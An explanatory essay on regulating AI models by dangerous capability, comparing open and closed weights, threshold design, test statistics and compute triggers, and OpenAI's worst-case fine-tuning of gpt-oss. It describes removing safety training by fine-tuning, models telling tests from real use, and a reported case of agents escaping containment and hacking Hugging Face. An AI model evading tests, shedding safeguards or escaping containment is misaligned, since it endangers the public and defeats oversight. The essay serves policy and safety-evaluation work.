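# Regulating AI models by dangerous capability: one testing standard for open and closed models

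## Open models, closed models and the idea of a capability threshold

Capability-based regulation of AI is the idea that a model's legal duties should depend on what it can demonstrably do in dangerous fields, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. In August 2026 the idea was at the centre of a dispute in Washington. The White House had finished a voluntary scheme for testing the most advanced models before release, and Axios' *Scoop* reported that it covered closed models, which users reach only through a service the developer runs, and left out open ones, which anyone may download. Critics asked why a published model with the same abilities should go untested. (Officials were soon preparing to bring open models in after all, according to PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026).)

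Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, illustrated the complaint with two versions of a Meta model in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026). Meta sells access to Muse Spark 1.1 as a closed model, and in August it planned to publish the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy argued that this plan gives Meta no reason to skip the testing that version 1.1 should get. Whether he is right depends partly on how publishing a model affects it and partly on what "the same" testing should cover.

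### What weights are

A language model is a very long calculation. It converts text into numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and produces a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. They start out random, and training on an enormous quantity of text adjusts them little by little until the predictions become good. Further training adjusts the same weights to shape how the model behaves, including which requests it refuses, so the weights hold both the model's knowledge and its refusals.

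A large model can have hundreds of billions of weights. Even a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive. Copying a model is therefore very cheap, although developing a leading one costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence guided by more than 100 experts.

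A model's weights are useless without some instructions for running them. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) therefore defines an open-weight model as one whose developer provides the complete weights, the tokenizer (which splits text into the pieces the model reads), a full description of the architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input. Someone with all of these can see every probability the model calculates, while a customer of a closed service may see only the finished text.

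People often call such models "open source", which usually overstates how open they are. Open-source software comes with its code and a permissive licence. Most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and training code, and some attach restrictive licences, as Meta has done with its Llama models. Outsiders can't rebuild a model from scratch without the data and code, but they don't need to if they have the finished weights, so the missing pieces matter less for questions of danger than one might expect. Licence terms are also a weak barrier. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Chinese users put Meta's models to military uses that the licence expressly forbade.

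### What publication changes

A closed model runs on the developer's computers, so every request and answer passes through them. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a host can monitor usage, limit how fast a customer sends requests, look for unusual activity, investigate abuse, revoke access, update the safeguards, or withdraw the model. The developer has none of these powers over a downloaded copy of an open model.

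They pass, in effect, to whoever holds the copy. That person can fine-tune the model by training it further on examples they choose, or quantize it by rounding its weights so that it runs on cheaper hardware. They can also combine it with other models, connect it to tools so that it acts as an agent, and give the result to someone else. They can do all of this without the developer's consent or knowledge.

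Most of what people do with that freedom is useful. A hospital can run the model on its own machines and keep its patients' records there. Speakers of a language that no large company supports can adapt a model to it, and researchers who can't afford to train a leading model can study the inner workings of one to find its flaws.

The same freedom extends to safeguards, the measures that stop a capable model from being used for harm. Some, such as refusals, are trained into the weights. Others, such as input and output filters and account monitoring, run outside the model on the host's computers. Someone who runs a downloaded copy on their own hardware can leave out the filters and monitoring, and can fine-tune the refusals away. Bengio and colleagues conclude that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones, but note that many users will have neither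 the skill nor the motive to try.

A developer also cannot take back an open model once people have downloaded it. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published a model named WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. By then several people had downloaded it, and 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reported that copies were soon all over the internet. Removing a model from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, may keep casual users from ever finding a copy, but a determined user will probably find one, and nobody can recall the copies already saved on private drives.

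Repairs run into the same difficulty. A host that discovers a flaw can fix it for every customer at once, whereas a developer that has published its weights can offer a corrected version and hope that people install it. The move goes in one direction only: a company can publish a closed model next year, but it can't close a model that it published last year. (A thief who copied a closed model's weights could bring about much the same situation without the developer's consent. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025.)

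### Between closed and open

Developers have more choices than the two categories used so far, "open" and "closed". The table below adapts a scale that Bengio and colleagues use, with their examples, and adds the vetted download.

| Arrangement | What outsiders can do | Who holds the weights | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing; the model stays inside the company | The developer | Flamingo (Google) |
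| Hosted service | Use the model through an app, or send it requests from their own software | The developer | Midjourney v7, Claude 4 |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Train a customised version on the developer's computers | The developer | GPT-5 |
| Vetted download | Run and alter the model, once the developer has approved them | The developer and approved recipients | Weights shared with selected researchers |
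| Public weights | Run, alter and copy the model | Anyone | Llama 4, DeepSeek R1 |
| Weights, data and code | All of that, and study how the developer trained it | Anyone | BLOOM (with some limits on use) |

Hosted fine-tuning lets outsiders change how a closed model behaves, and MacCarthy points out that they can remove safety features this way too. But the altered version stays on the developer's computers, where the developer can inspect it and switch it off.

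Vetted download is the other arrangement that blurs the boundary between open and closed models. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications and information agency, describes it as giving weights to vetted researchers but not to the general public. It works only if those researchers don't share the file. It is also easy to confuse with "gated" downloads on Hugging Face, where users must complete a form set by the developer before they can download the file. Some forms ask for substantial information, but *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) explains that users often need only agree to share a username and an email address. For regulatory purposes, a model behind that kind of form is public.

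A developer can also move a model along the scale over time. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, by Thinking Machines, the company behind the Inkling models, describes one way to do this. Before publishing weights, a developer can offer monitored access through its own service, then hosted fine-tuning, and can give vetted defenders a chance to prepare. The developer widens access at each step only if evidence from earlier steps supports it. Under this approach, knowing that a model is closed now may reveal little about whether it will still be closed in a few months.

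### Three possible triggers

Any regulation of AI models needs a criterion for which models it covers. The criterion can be a model's status as open or closed, its size, or its capability.

A model's status is whether its weights are public. The American scheme of August 2026 relied partly on status, since it covered only closed models. They also had to have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, though Axios found no clear definition of either. Status is easy to check, but it is very weak evidence of what a model is like. Among the ten most-downloaded open-weight text models on Hugging Face in July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found some about 400 times larger than others.

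Size, in this context, usually means training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to carry systemic risk, which brings extra duties. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would take more than 300 years to reach that threshold, and ten thousand such chips running at full speed would take about twelve days. A developer can estimate the figure before training begins, but it does not measure what the model can do, which is the source of the danger.

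A model's capability is what it can do when somebody tests it. A capability threshold is a stated degree of ability in a dangerous field that triggers extra duties or, in the American scheme, an invitation to cooperate. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the executive order of June 2026 behind that scheme, calls for such a threshold. President Trump told officials in the order to build a classified benchmark of advanced cyber abilities and to determine the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", which makes it eligible for voluntary government testing before release. The order contains no condition about whether a model is open or closed. Officials added that condition later, in the framework they wrote to carry out the order.

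Rules based on whether a model is closed, how much compute it was trained with, or what it can do may cover different models. Suppose one company spends 5 × 10^25 operations training a closed model that can break into well-defended networks. A second company, using more efficient methods, reaches the same skill with a tenth of the compute and publishes the weights. A rule that applies only to closed models covers the first model but misses the second, as does a rule with a threshold of 10^25 operations. A capability rule covers both if the tests detect the skill. Suppose a third model is also closed and was trained with as much compute as the first, but it translates very well and can't hack. The closed-model rule and the compute rule both cover it, but a rule based on cyber capability does not.

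### What "one standard" can mean

Regulators who choose capability as the trigger must still decide what it means to treat open and closed models alike. A call for "one standard" may mean the same capability threshold, the same test, or the same duties afterwards, and someone can support one of these while rejecting another.

Drink-driving law also has a limit, a breath test and a penalty. In most of the United States, the limit for an ordinary driver is 0.08 percent blood alcohol, and for the driver of a heavy truck it is 0.04 percent. The police can use the same device on both, so whether the two drivers face one standard depends on which part of the law is meant.

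For AI, the same capability line means that the same level of ability counts as dangerous in every model. If the line is "can find and exploit an unknown flaw in widely used software without human help", it applies to both Muse Spark 1.1 and Muse Spark 1.2. A government that wanted to be stricter with open models could set a lower line for them, such as the ability to do the same thing with an expert's guidance.

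The same test means that both models face the same tasks, with the same tools and the same effort from testers. Both models must also be in the same condition when tested. Testers could examine each model as its developer releases it, with its refusals working, or they could first strip the safeguards from both. Either procedure treats the two models evenly, but a model might stay below the threshold under one and cross it under the other.

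"The same duties" means that developers have the same obligations once a model crosses the threshold. Suppose the duty is to watch for customers who misuse the model and cut them off. A company that hosts its model can do that, but one that has published its weights can't, so imposing this duty on everyone would in practice forbid publication above the threshold. A law that demanded only what both kinds of developer can do would have to drop the monitoring requirement, even for closed models. Alternatively, a law could prescribe a result and let developers choose the means. MacCarthy takes this approach when he says that developers should have to reduce risks to an acceptable level whether or not they publish. The requirement is then the same for everyone, but the work needed to comply may be very different, and developers of some open models may be able to comply only by not publishing them.

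Much of the August dispute is easier to follow when these meanings are kept apart. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, defended the exemption for open models in *Trump's AI exemption isn't an oversight gap. It's a national security masterstroke* (Washington Examiner, 2026). He accepts capability as the trigger, writing at the end that "Capability should trigger scrutiny," but he objects to a common test. He argues that users can turn a published model into thousands of variants, so a federal test of the original could be out of date within days, and he would rather test the systems that people use. Bengio and colleagues also depart from a common test, but they want developers of open models to run the established assessments for closed models and then additional ones, because bad actors can alter what they download. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* differs on the consequences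 and would bar the release of frontier systems in its third tier as open weights.

The main positions on open models differ over the same three things: the threshold, the test and the duties. A single standard, taken in full, makes all three the same for open and closed models. Those who want a stricter threshold for open models would have duties begin at a lower level of capability, but may still accept a common test. An exemption would take open models out of the scheme, so the threshold would not apply to them. A fourth position keeps one threshold and one test but varies the duties according to what each developer can still control. MacCarthy's question about Muse Spark 1.2 concerns both the test and the duties, because he wants Meta to put the model through the same testing and also to remove the risk that it attacks other companies' websites. Someone could agree to the testing and still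 doubt that Meta can answer for that risk once the weights are on other people's machines.

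## How a danger threshold is defined and measured

Before a government can give Muse Spark 1.1 and Muse Spark 1.2 the same test, someone has to decide which result would count as dangerous. Testers can't measure danger directly, so they give a model tasks and count how many it solves. Inferring the risk of harm from that count requires a fairly long chain of assumptions.

### From a feared harm to a score

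A government worried about criminals using AI to black out a region first has to specify how severe a blackout must be to matter. It could use the figures in California's AI safety law, SB 53, which according to the National Law Review are death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. If the government adds a likelihood, such as one chance in a thousand per year, it has a risk threshold, a stated limit on how likely and how severe a harm may be.

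The next step is to choose a scenario. In this one, the attackers have to break into a power company's office network, get from there to the machines that control the grid, switch off the power, and stop engineers from switching it back on. Suppose a moderately skilled group without AI would manage these four steps with probabilities of 0.9, 0.05, 0.8 and 0.8. If the steps are independent, the whole attack succeeds about 2.9 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.8). A model that makes the office break-in certain raises this only to 3.2 percent, but a model that raises the chance of reaching the control machines from 0.05 to 0.5 makes the attack ten times as likely to succeed.

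So the ability to test for is getting from the office to the controls. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call this kind of ability a bottleneck capability, meaning one whose presence or absence most directly determines whether the harm can happen. (They wrote the framework for Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open models.)

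The government can't test a model on a real power company, so it commissions 40 simulated networks. In each one, the model starts in the office part of the network and has to reach the controls. Finally, the government sets the capability threshold, which a model crosses if it reaches the controls in at least half of the networks.

Any of these steps can go wrong. The definition of harm may be too narrow. If it counts only billion-dollar incidents, it misses five blackouts that cost $300 million each, or $1.5 billion in total. The scenario may omit the route that attackers would take, such as bribing an engineer who has access to the controls.

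A mistake about the bottleneck is harder to notice. A model that gives modest help with every step might raise the four probabilities to 1, 0.1, 0.95 and 0.95. The attack would then succeed 9 percent of the time, three times as often as before. But the model would help only slightly with the step that the government tests, so it could easily stay under the threshold.

Test scores can also overstate or understate the danger. A simulated network with no defenders is easier to attack than a real one, so a model may do better in the test than it would in practice. A model with bad tools or too little time will fail at things it could otherwise do. Testers call the effort to bring out the most a model can do "elicitation". Tse and colleagues also warn that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so their test results may not reliably predict what they do elsewhere.

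Tests also become less informative as models improve. Once a model gets through all 40 networks, testers know that it can handle the hardest one but not how much more it can do. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities models need for AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

The score also depends on how many attempts the test allows. A model with a 20 percent chance of getting through a network on one attempt has a 67 percent chance of getting through at least once in five, if the attempts are independent. An attacker who can fail without being noticed will try five times, so a threshold is incomplete unless it states the number of attempts.

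Finally, outsiders may not be able to check how testers interpreted the results. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) explains that METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Even people who had seen the redacted evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. If legal duties depended on such a judgement, a court would have little basis for a decision.

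### When the score is close to the line

Suppose the model gets through 22 of the 40 networks, or 55 percent, and the threshold is 50 percent. Has the model crossed it?

The 40 networks are a sample of all the networks that the testers might have built, and a different 40 would probably have produced a different score. The standard error, the usual measure of this variation, is the square root of 0.55 × 0.45 / 40, or about 8 percentage points. A 95 percent interval extends roughly two standard errors in each direction, so it runs from about 40 percent to about 70 percent. The model's true success rate could be comfortably below the line or far above it. (A model with a true rate of exactly 50 percent would get through 22 or more networks about a third of the time.)

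A regulator who acts on the estimate alone would treat 55 percent as a crossing. This approach is simple and gives a clear answer. But with 40 tasks, the regulator would also flag a model with a true rate of 45 percent almost a third of the time, and would miss one with a true rate of 60 percent about 7 percent of the time.

A more cautious regulator could act on the upper bound and treat a model as dangerous if it might plausibly be over the threshold. A score of 22 would then count as dangerous, and so would a score of 14, or 35 percent, because its interval just reaches 50 percent (using the Wilson formula, a common method for small samples). The regulator would miss very few dangerous models this way but would raise many more false alarms. Developers who believe their model is safe would have a reason to test it thoroughly, since they could narrow the interval by paying for more tasks.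 If the regulator instead had to show that the lower bound is over the threshold, a model would have to get through 27 of the 40 networks to count as dangerous, and developers would benefit from short, imprecise tests.

The regulator could also postpone the decision until it has results from more tasks. With 160 networks and the same 55 percent score, the interval is about 47 to 63 percent, which still includes the line. With 400, ten times the original number, it is about 50.1 to 59.8 percent, which puts the lower bound just above the line. Experts must build and check each new network. Somebody must also decide whether the developer may release the model in the meantime, which matters more for open models because nobody can recall published weights. A sensible compromise is to restrict the model provisionally if the upper bound is above the line, and lift the restrictions if further testing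 brings that bound below it.

Adding tasks reduces only sampling error. If 400 networks are minor variations on ten designs, they provide much less information than 400 distinct designs would. If the testers gave the model poor tools, the whole interval is too low, even if it is narrow.

Close scores occur in practice. On a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, Mythos Preview scored 54.8 percent and Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* by the blogger thezvi (2026). Even if each model had faced 400 independent tasks, chance alone could explain the gap, yet a threshold of 52 percent would separate the two models.

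### What the line is measured against

The 50 percent line in the blackout example is absolute, meaning that a model crosses it by meeting a stated standard, regardless of what other models can do. Because an absolute line doesn't move, developers can aim to stay under it. But whoever sets the line has to know how much ability is dangerous, and that amount changes. If power companies improve their defences, models over the old line may become harmless.

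Tse and colleagues would judge a model by what it can do, where people use it and who might misuse it, and then compare all three with society's capacity to withstand the harm. The same model could then be over the threshold in one country and under it in another. This describes risk reasonably well, but a developer couldn't work out its legal position from a test score alone.

A relative line, such as the American scheme's requirement of "state-of-the-art" capabilities, compares a model with the best one that exists. Officials don't have to estimate what level of ability is dangerous, and the number of covered models stays small. But the line moves whenever the best model improves. Suppose a law covers every model within ten points of the best, and the best score on the 40 networks rises from 40 percent in 2027 to 80 percent in 2029. The law would cover a model that scores 35 percent in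 2027 but not one that scores 65 percent in 2029, even if the power grid is still as vulnerable.

A law with a relative threshold is also hard to follow. A developer who starts training a model can't tell whether the law will cover it, because that depends on what competitors release in the meantime. Officials have to keep an up-to-date ranking, decide whether it includes models that companies use only internally, and decide whether duties lapse when a better model appears. If the best open models trail the best closed ones by a few months, a narrow enough threshold exempts them without mentioning weights.

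Tse and colleagues want the most intensive testing for open models that exceed the best closed ones, standard testing for those that match them, and lighter measures for those well below. They reason that a release adds little marginal risk, the risk beyond what existing models and tools already allow, if people can easily get the same abilities elsewhere. But they also point out that increases too small to look important individually can add up over successive releases. If ten releases in a row each raise the chance of a successful attack by a tenth, the chance ends up about 2.6 times as high.

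An uplift threshold is based on how much better a person does at a dangerous task with the model than without it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a typical test for biological weapons in which novices attempt a simulation of the core steps, some with the model and some without, and testers compare the success rates. This comes closer to the real concern than counting the tasks the model solves alone, but it is slower and more expensive because it needs human participants.

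The threshold must specify whether to express the difference in success rates as a ratio or in percentage points. If 5 percent of novices succeed without the model and 15 percent with it, their success rate triples but rises by only ten points. If experts go from 60 to 75 percent, their rate rises by fifteen points but is only 1.25 times as high. A threshold of twice the success rate would flag only the novice result, while a threshold of twelve points would flag only the expert result.

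The threshold must also state what the people without the model are allowed to use. A new model may produce large uplift compared with a search engine alone, but almost none compared with last year's best model. If the baseline keeps improving, an uplift threshold is therefore in effect a relative one, and it tends to drift upwards as other relative thresholds do.

Any of these lines can be paired with an earlier warning line. The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, uses red lines for unacceptable outcomes and yellow lines for early-warning indicators that call for stronger safety measures. Tse and colleagues adopt the same system. In the blackout example, the government might set the red line at 50 percent and the yellow line at 30 percent. If models tend to improve by 15 points between rounds of testing, the 20-point gap gives the developer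 about one round to prepare.

Tse and colleagues then sort open models into three zones: green for full release, yellow for restricted or gradual release, and red for no release until someone evaluates the model again. They would set the triggers lower for open models than for closed ones. Having two lines also makes measurement error less serious. A model that scores 55 percent when its true rate is 45 percent falls on the wrong side of the red line, but it is well past the yellow line either way.

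### How companies phrase their thresholds

The leading AI companies set capability thresholds in their own safety frameworks. According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers name in advance the capabilities that would pose intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards, such as the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Forum says the frameworks also set out how test results affect decisions about developing or releasing a model.

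OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, has two capability levels. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and one with "Critical" capability could open new routes. For biology, OpenAI defined the High level partly by uplift to novices, meaning how much more a model helps them than the tools available in 2021 did. Because that baseline is fixed, progress in other AI models doesn't reduce a model's uplift.

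The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses danger thresholds called "Critical Capability Levels". The company sets them by working through scenarios to find the minimum capability a model would need to play a part in severe harm. It also runs early-warning tests, which are meant to raise an alert before a model reaches one of the levels.

Anthropic built its policy around AI Safety Levels, which tied particular capabilities to required safeguards. Its August 2026 risk report is structured differently. According to thezvi, it assesses each type of risk by threat model and by AI model, covering current capabilities, behaviour, mitigations and the overall level of risk. A test score in such a report is one piece of evidence for a judgement about risk.

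Reasonable people could disagree about whether a model makes an existing route to severe harm easier, and a company applying its own policy decides for itself. A legislature that put the same phrase into law would have to add a test and a score, or appoint an agency to choose them.

### Deciding which models to test

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues against using capability tests as the only trigger for regulation, because careful testing is too expensive to carry out on every model. Small companies couldn't afford the tests, and testers would run thousands of evaluations on models that obviously posed no risk. The article recommends using a compute threshold to choose which models to test, then using the test results to determine the restrictions.

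*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) makes the fullest case for using compute in this way. Models trained with more compute tend to predict text better, and better prediction tends to go with greater ability. A developer can estimate how much compute it will use before there is a model to test, and outsiders, such as the company that rents out the chips, can verify the figure. The threshold is difficult to evade because using less compute generally produces a weaker model. Compute also costs money, so the burden falls on companies that can afford it. But Heim and Koessler call compute an imperfect proxy for risk and would leave the choice of safeguards to more precise measures, such as capability tests.

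Sara Hooker, then the head of the research lab Cohere For AI, argued against compute thresholds in a 2024 essay. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) summarises the case. Better data, further training and access to tools can all make a model more capable with little extra compute. Capability is also an incomplete guide to risk, which depends on how people use the model and what its developer has done to make it safe. And a fixed number gives developers a reason to stay just below it. (Cohere develops models itself, so it has an interest in the outcome.)

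Cohere's examples are weaker than they first appear. One is that Falcon 180B, with 180 billion weights, performs worse than Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion. But compute also depends on the amount of training text. A common rule of thumb estimates it by multiplying the number of weights by the number of pieces of training text and then by six. Falcon's developers used about 3.5 trillion pieces and Meta used about 15 trillion for Llama 3, which gives roughly 3.8 × 10^24 operations for Falcon and 7 × 10^23 for Llama. Falcon is therefore about 22 times larger but used only about five times as much compute. Llama still performs better with less compute, which supports Hooker's point, but both models are below the European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations (Falcon by a factor of less than three), so that threshold would have treated them alike.

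Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges what the thresholds are for. They accept that more efficient methods weaken the link between a given amount of compute and a given level of risk, but they expected this to happen gradually, giving regulators time to adjust the threshold.

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of those models had advanced the frontier. The figure covers the later stages of training as well as the first, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Heim and Koessler recommend counting only the first stage, which would make the totals even smaller.

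This is a serious problem for a threshold of 10^26, even if its only purpose is to choose models for testing. Testing a harmless model wastes some effort, but if the threshold misses a dangerous one, nobody is obliged to test it and the mistake may go unnoticed. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) had already warned that efficiency gains could produce riskier models below 10^26, and noted that DeepSeek's latest models fell below it.

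California's SB 53 may be an early example of a law whose threshold misses dangerous behavior. OpenAI's agents broke out of a contained environment and hacked Hugging Face, but the state said the incident didn't meet the law's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, blames this on reliance on a training compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese news report on the company's compute figures.

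However, Kaplan's statement is only about most of the models. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on backslashN's post, thinks the strongest Claude models may well have used more than 10^26 operations. If so, the filter would still have caught the models most in need of testing. But it may not keep catching such models, because Nesov also guesses that new methods made training about three times as efficient in 2026. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in a little over two years.

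Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs since June 2026. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that this is about a hundredth of the level of leading models and could burden smaller developers, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). McCandlish answers that the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most, because he believes it trains its models more efficiently than its competitors. That may be true among large companies, but a small one would still have to pay for a test. A government could reduce the cost by making the first test short and giving the full set of tasks only to models that do well on it.

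Another option is to replace compute with a measure closer to ability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Developers would promise not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool. Loss reflects better methods as well as more compute, so a more efficient developer couldn't avoid the limit so easily. But it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as writing code, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in their ability to break into a network.

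Transformer discusses a less elegant solution from versions of SB 1047, an earlier California bill that would have covered both models above a compute threshold and models with similar capabilities. Transformer calls this "a bit of a fudge", since a developer must have some idea of what a model can do before knowing whether the law requires a test. But this approach closes the gap that Anthropic's figures revealed, and a short screening test would give developers that initial idea of a model's capabilities.

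## Which version of the model is tested

In August 2025 OpenAI gave two versions of one model the same questions about making biological weapons. The version it planned to publish scored zero because it refused to answer. The other version, which OpenAI had trained further, beat the human expert baseline of about 20 percent. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports both results. A law that applied to models scoring above 15 percent on those questions would have covered only the second version.

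Customers of a closed model get something like the first version, plus any filters and monitoring the host adds. Once the weights are public, people can make the second version themselves. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) points to thousands of open text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Tse and colleagues would therefore judge a closed model as its provider runs it, and an open model by the greatest capability a well-resourced group could get from its weights.

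Some closed models can be altered too, because their developers sell fine-tuning. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers used fine-tuning to remove safeguards from the closed model GPT-3.5 Turbo, and concludes that restricting open models does not fix the more basic weakness. That conclusion goes too far, since the host keeps control of the altered version. Removing safeguards is far cheaper, and irreversible, when the weights are public, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, which cites a team that undid the safety training of a Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights for less than $200 of computing. But the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiment means that a test of a closed model should include any changes its customers can make.

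### Four conditions for one test

Suppose testers run one model on the 40 simulated networks from the blackout example, under four conditions. The scores below are invented, and the threshold is again half the networks, or 20.

| Condition | Networks solved | Access that testers need |
|---|---|---|
| Product with its safeguards | 3 | A customer account |
| Model without safeguards | 14 | The weights, or a version from the developer that doesn't refuse |
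| Model with tools and strong elicitation | 19 | The same, with permission for many long runs |
| Model after further training for the task | 23 | The weights or the developer's help, and hardware for training |

Testing the product is the cheapest of the four options. It shows roughly what an ordinary user could do, and it is the only option that includes filters and monitoring. But a score of 3 could mean either that the model is weak or that it refused the task. Even for customers, the score is only a minimum for what they can get from the model, since a persistent customer can reword a request or split it into parts that look harmless.

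Testing a model with its safeguards removed shows whether a low score comes from lack of ability or from refusal. The score of 14 shows what someone could do after defeating every safeguard, without adding any skill to the model. Only the developer can supply such a version of a closed model, whereas testers can make one from open weights at fairly low cost. Testers have to remove the safeguards carefully, because a clumsy removal can also weaken the model and make it look safer than it is. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) found that one way of removing refusals typically lowered scores on harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 points, while another barely affected them.

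The third condition adds the help a skilled user would give the model, such as a web browser, a terminal for running commands, more time to reason and repeated attempts. The score measures what such a user could get from the model without changing its weights. Most of the expense is computing and the time of experts in the field who can tell why the model is failing.

Training a model further on the dangerous task comes closest to showing the most it can do. This takes specialist data and possibly millions of dollars of computing, and it leaves the testers with a dangerous model to guard. OpenAI did not release the weights of the versions it made this way.

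Even a score of 23 doesn't show the most the model can do, because better testers might have reached 30. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can reveal that a model is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe." A "worst case" is therefore only the worst that a particular attacker could manage. Zhang wants developers to describe that attacker before testing begins, including their technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

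An open model should probably be tested against a strong attacker. Tse and colleagues point out that a professional team can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result, and ordinary users then only have to download it. Testing against an amateur working alone would miss this risk.

### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

The model in OpenAI's study was gpt-oss-120b, an open model with about 117 billion weights. Before publishing it, the company wanted to know whether an attacker could train it up to the "High" level of the Preparedness Framework in biology or hacking. (OpenAI left out the framework's third field, AI self-improvement, because the model was not close to the High level there.)

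Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, strong training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) puts the original training run at 2.1 million hours on H100 chips, which would cost about $4 million at $2 an hour. So this attacker seems to be limited more by expertise than by money.

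The researchers first trained the model to comply with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero while preserving its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and to solve expert problems, including finding mistakes that another model had inserted in laboratory protocols. For hacking, they trained a separate version on 264 security puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a program or cracks a code to find a hidden piece of text. They kept the professional-level puzzles for the final test.

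OpenAI compared the results with those of three open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, and of its closed model o3, which it had judged to be below the High level. The table shows how the biology version of gpt-oss did on OpenAI's four main tests.

| Subject of the test | Expert baseline | Compared with experts | Compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stages of making a biological threat | About 20% | Above | Below |
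| Obscure and hands-on knowledge | 80% | Below | One point above |
| Mistakes in published lab protocols | 54% | Below | Below |
| Mistakes in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | Below | Below |

(The model card puts o3 slightly ahead on the second test as well. Its figures come from the release version of gpt-oss and the study's from a nearly final one, so the two don't match exactly.)

The trained model was generally the most capable open model, but not by much. It was about level with Kimi K2 on obscure knowledge and slightly better than DeepSeek at finding mistakes in published protocols. On tests by SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, it scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek with a browser. The researchers did not train the rival models further, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with those models. That makes it more convincing that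 the marginal risk was small, but it does not show whether the rivals were already too dangerous.

The extra training did little to improve the model's hacking. The trained version scored three points below o3 on the professional puzzles and beat the original gpt-oss only by an amount within the margin of error. In five simulated networks, no model completed an attack without hints. Wallace and colleagues explain that the original model never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and that browsing helped it make progress only 4 percent of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up on a promising approach too soon.

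They also estimated what repeated attempts would achieve. If attempts were independent and each succeeded with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)^k. But a model that fails once often fails in the same way again, so they replaced the exponent k with k^α, where an α below 1 means each extra attempt helps less. In the earlier example of five attempts at 20 percent each, an α of 0.5 would cut the chance of success from 67 percent to 39 percent. Fitting this formula to the results, they estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each puzzle to solve 75 percent of the professional set. An attacker searching a downloaded program for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but one trying to go unnoticed on a live network probably couldn't.

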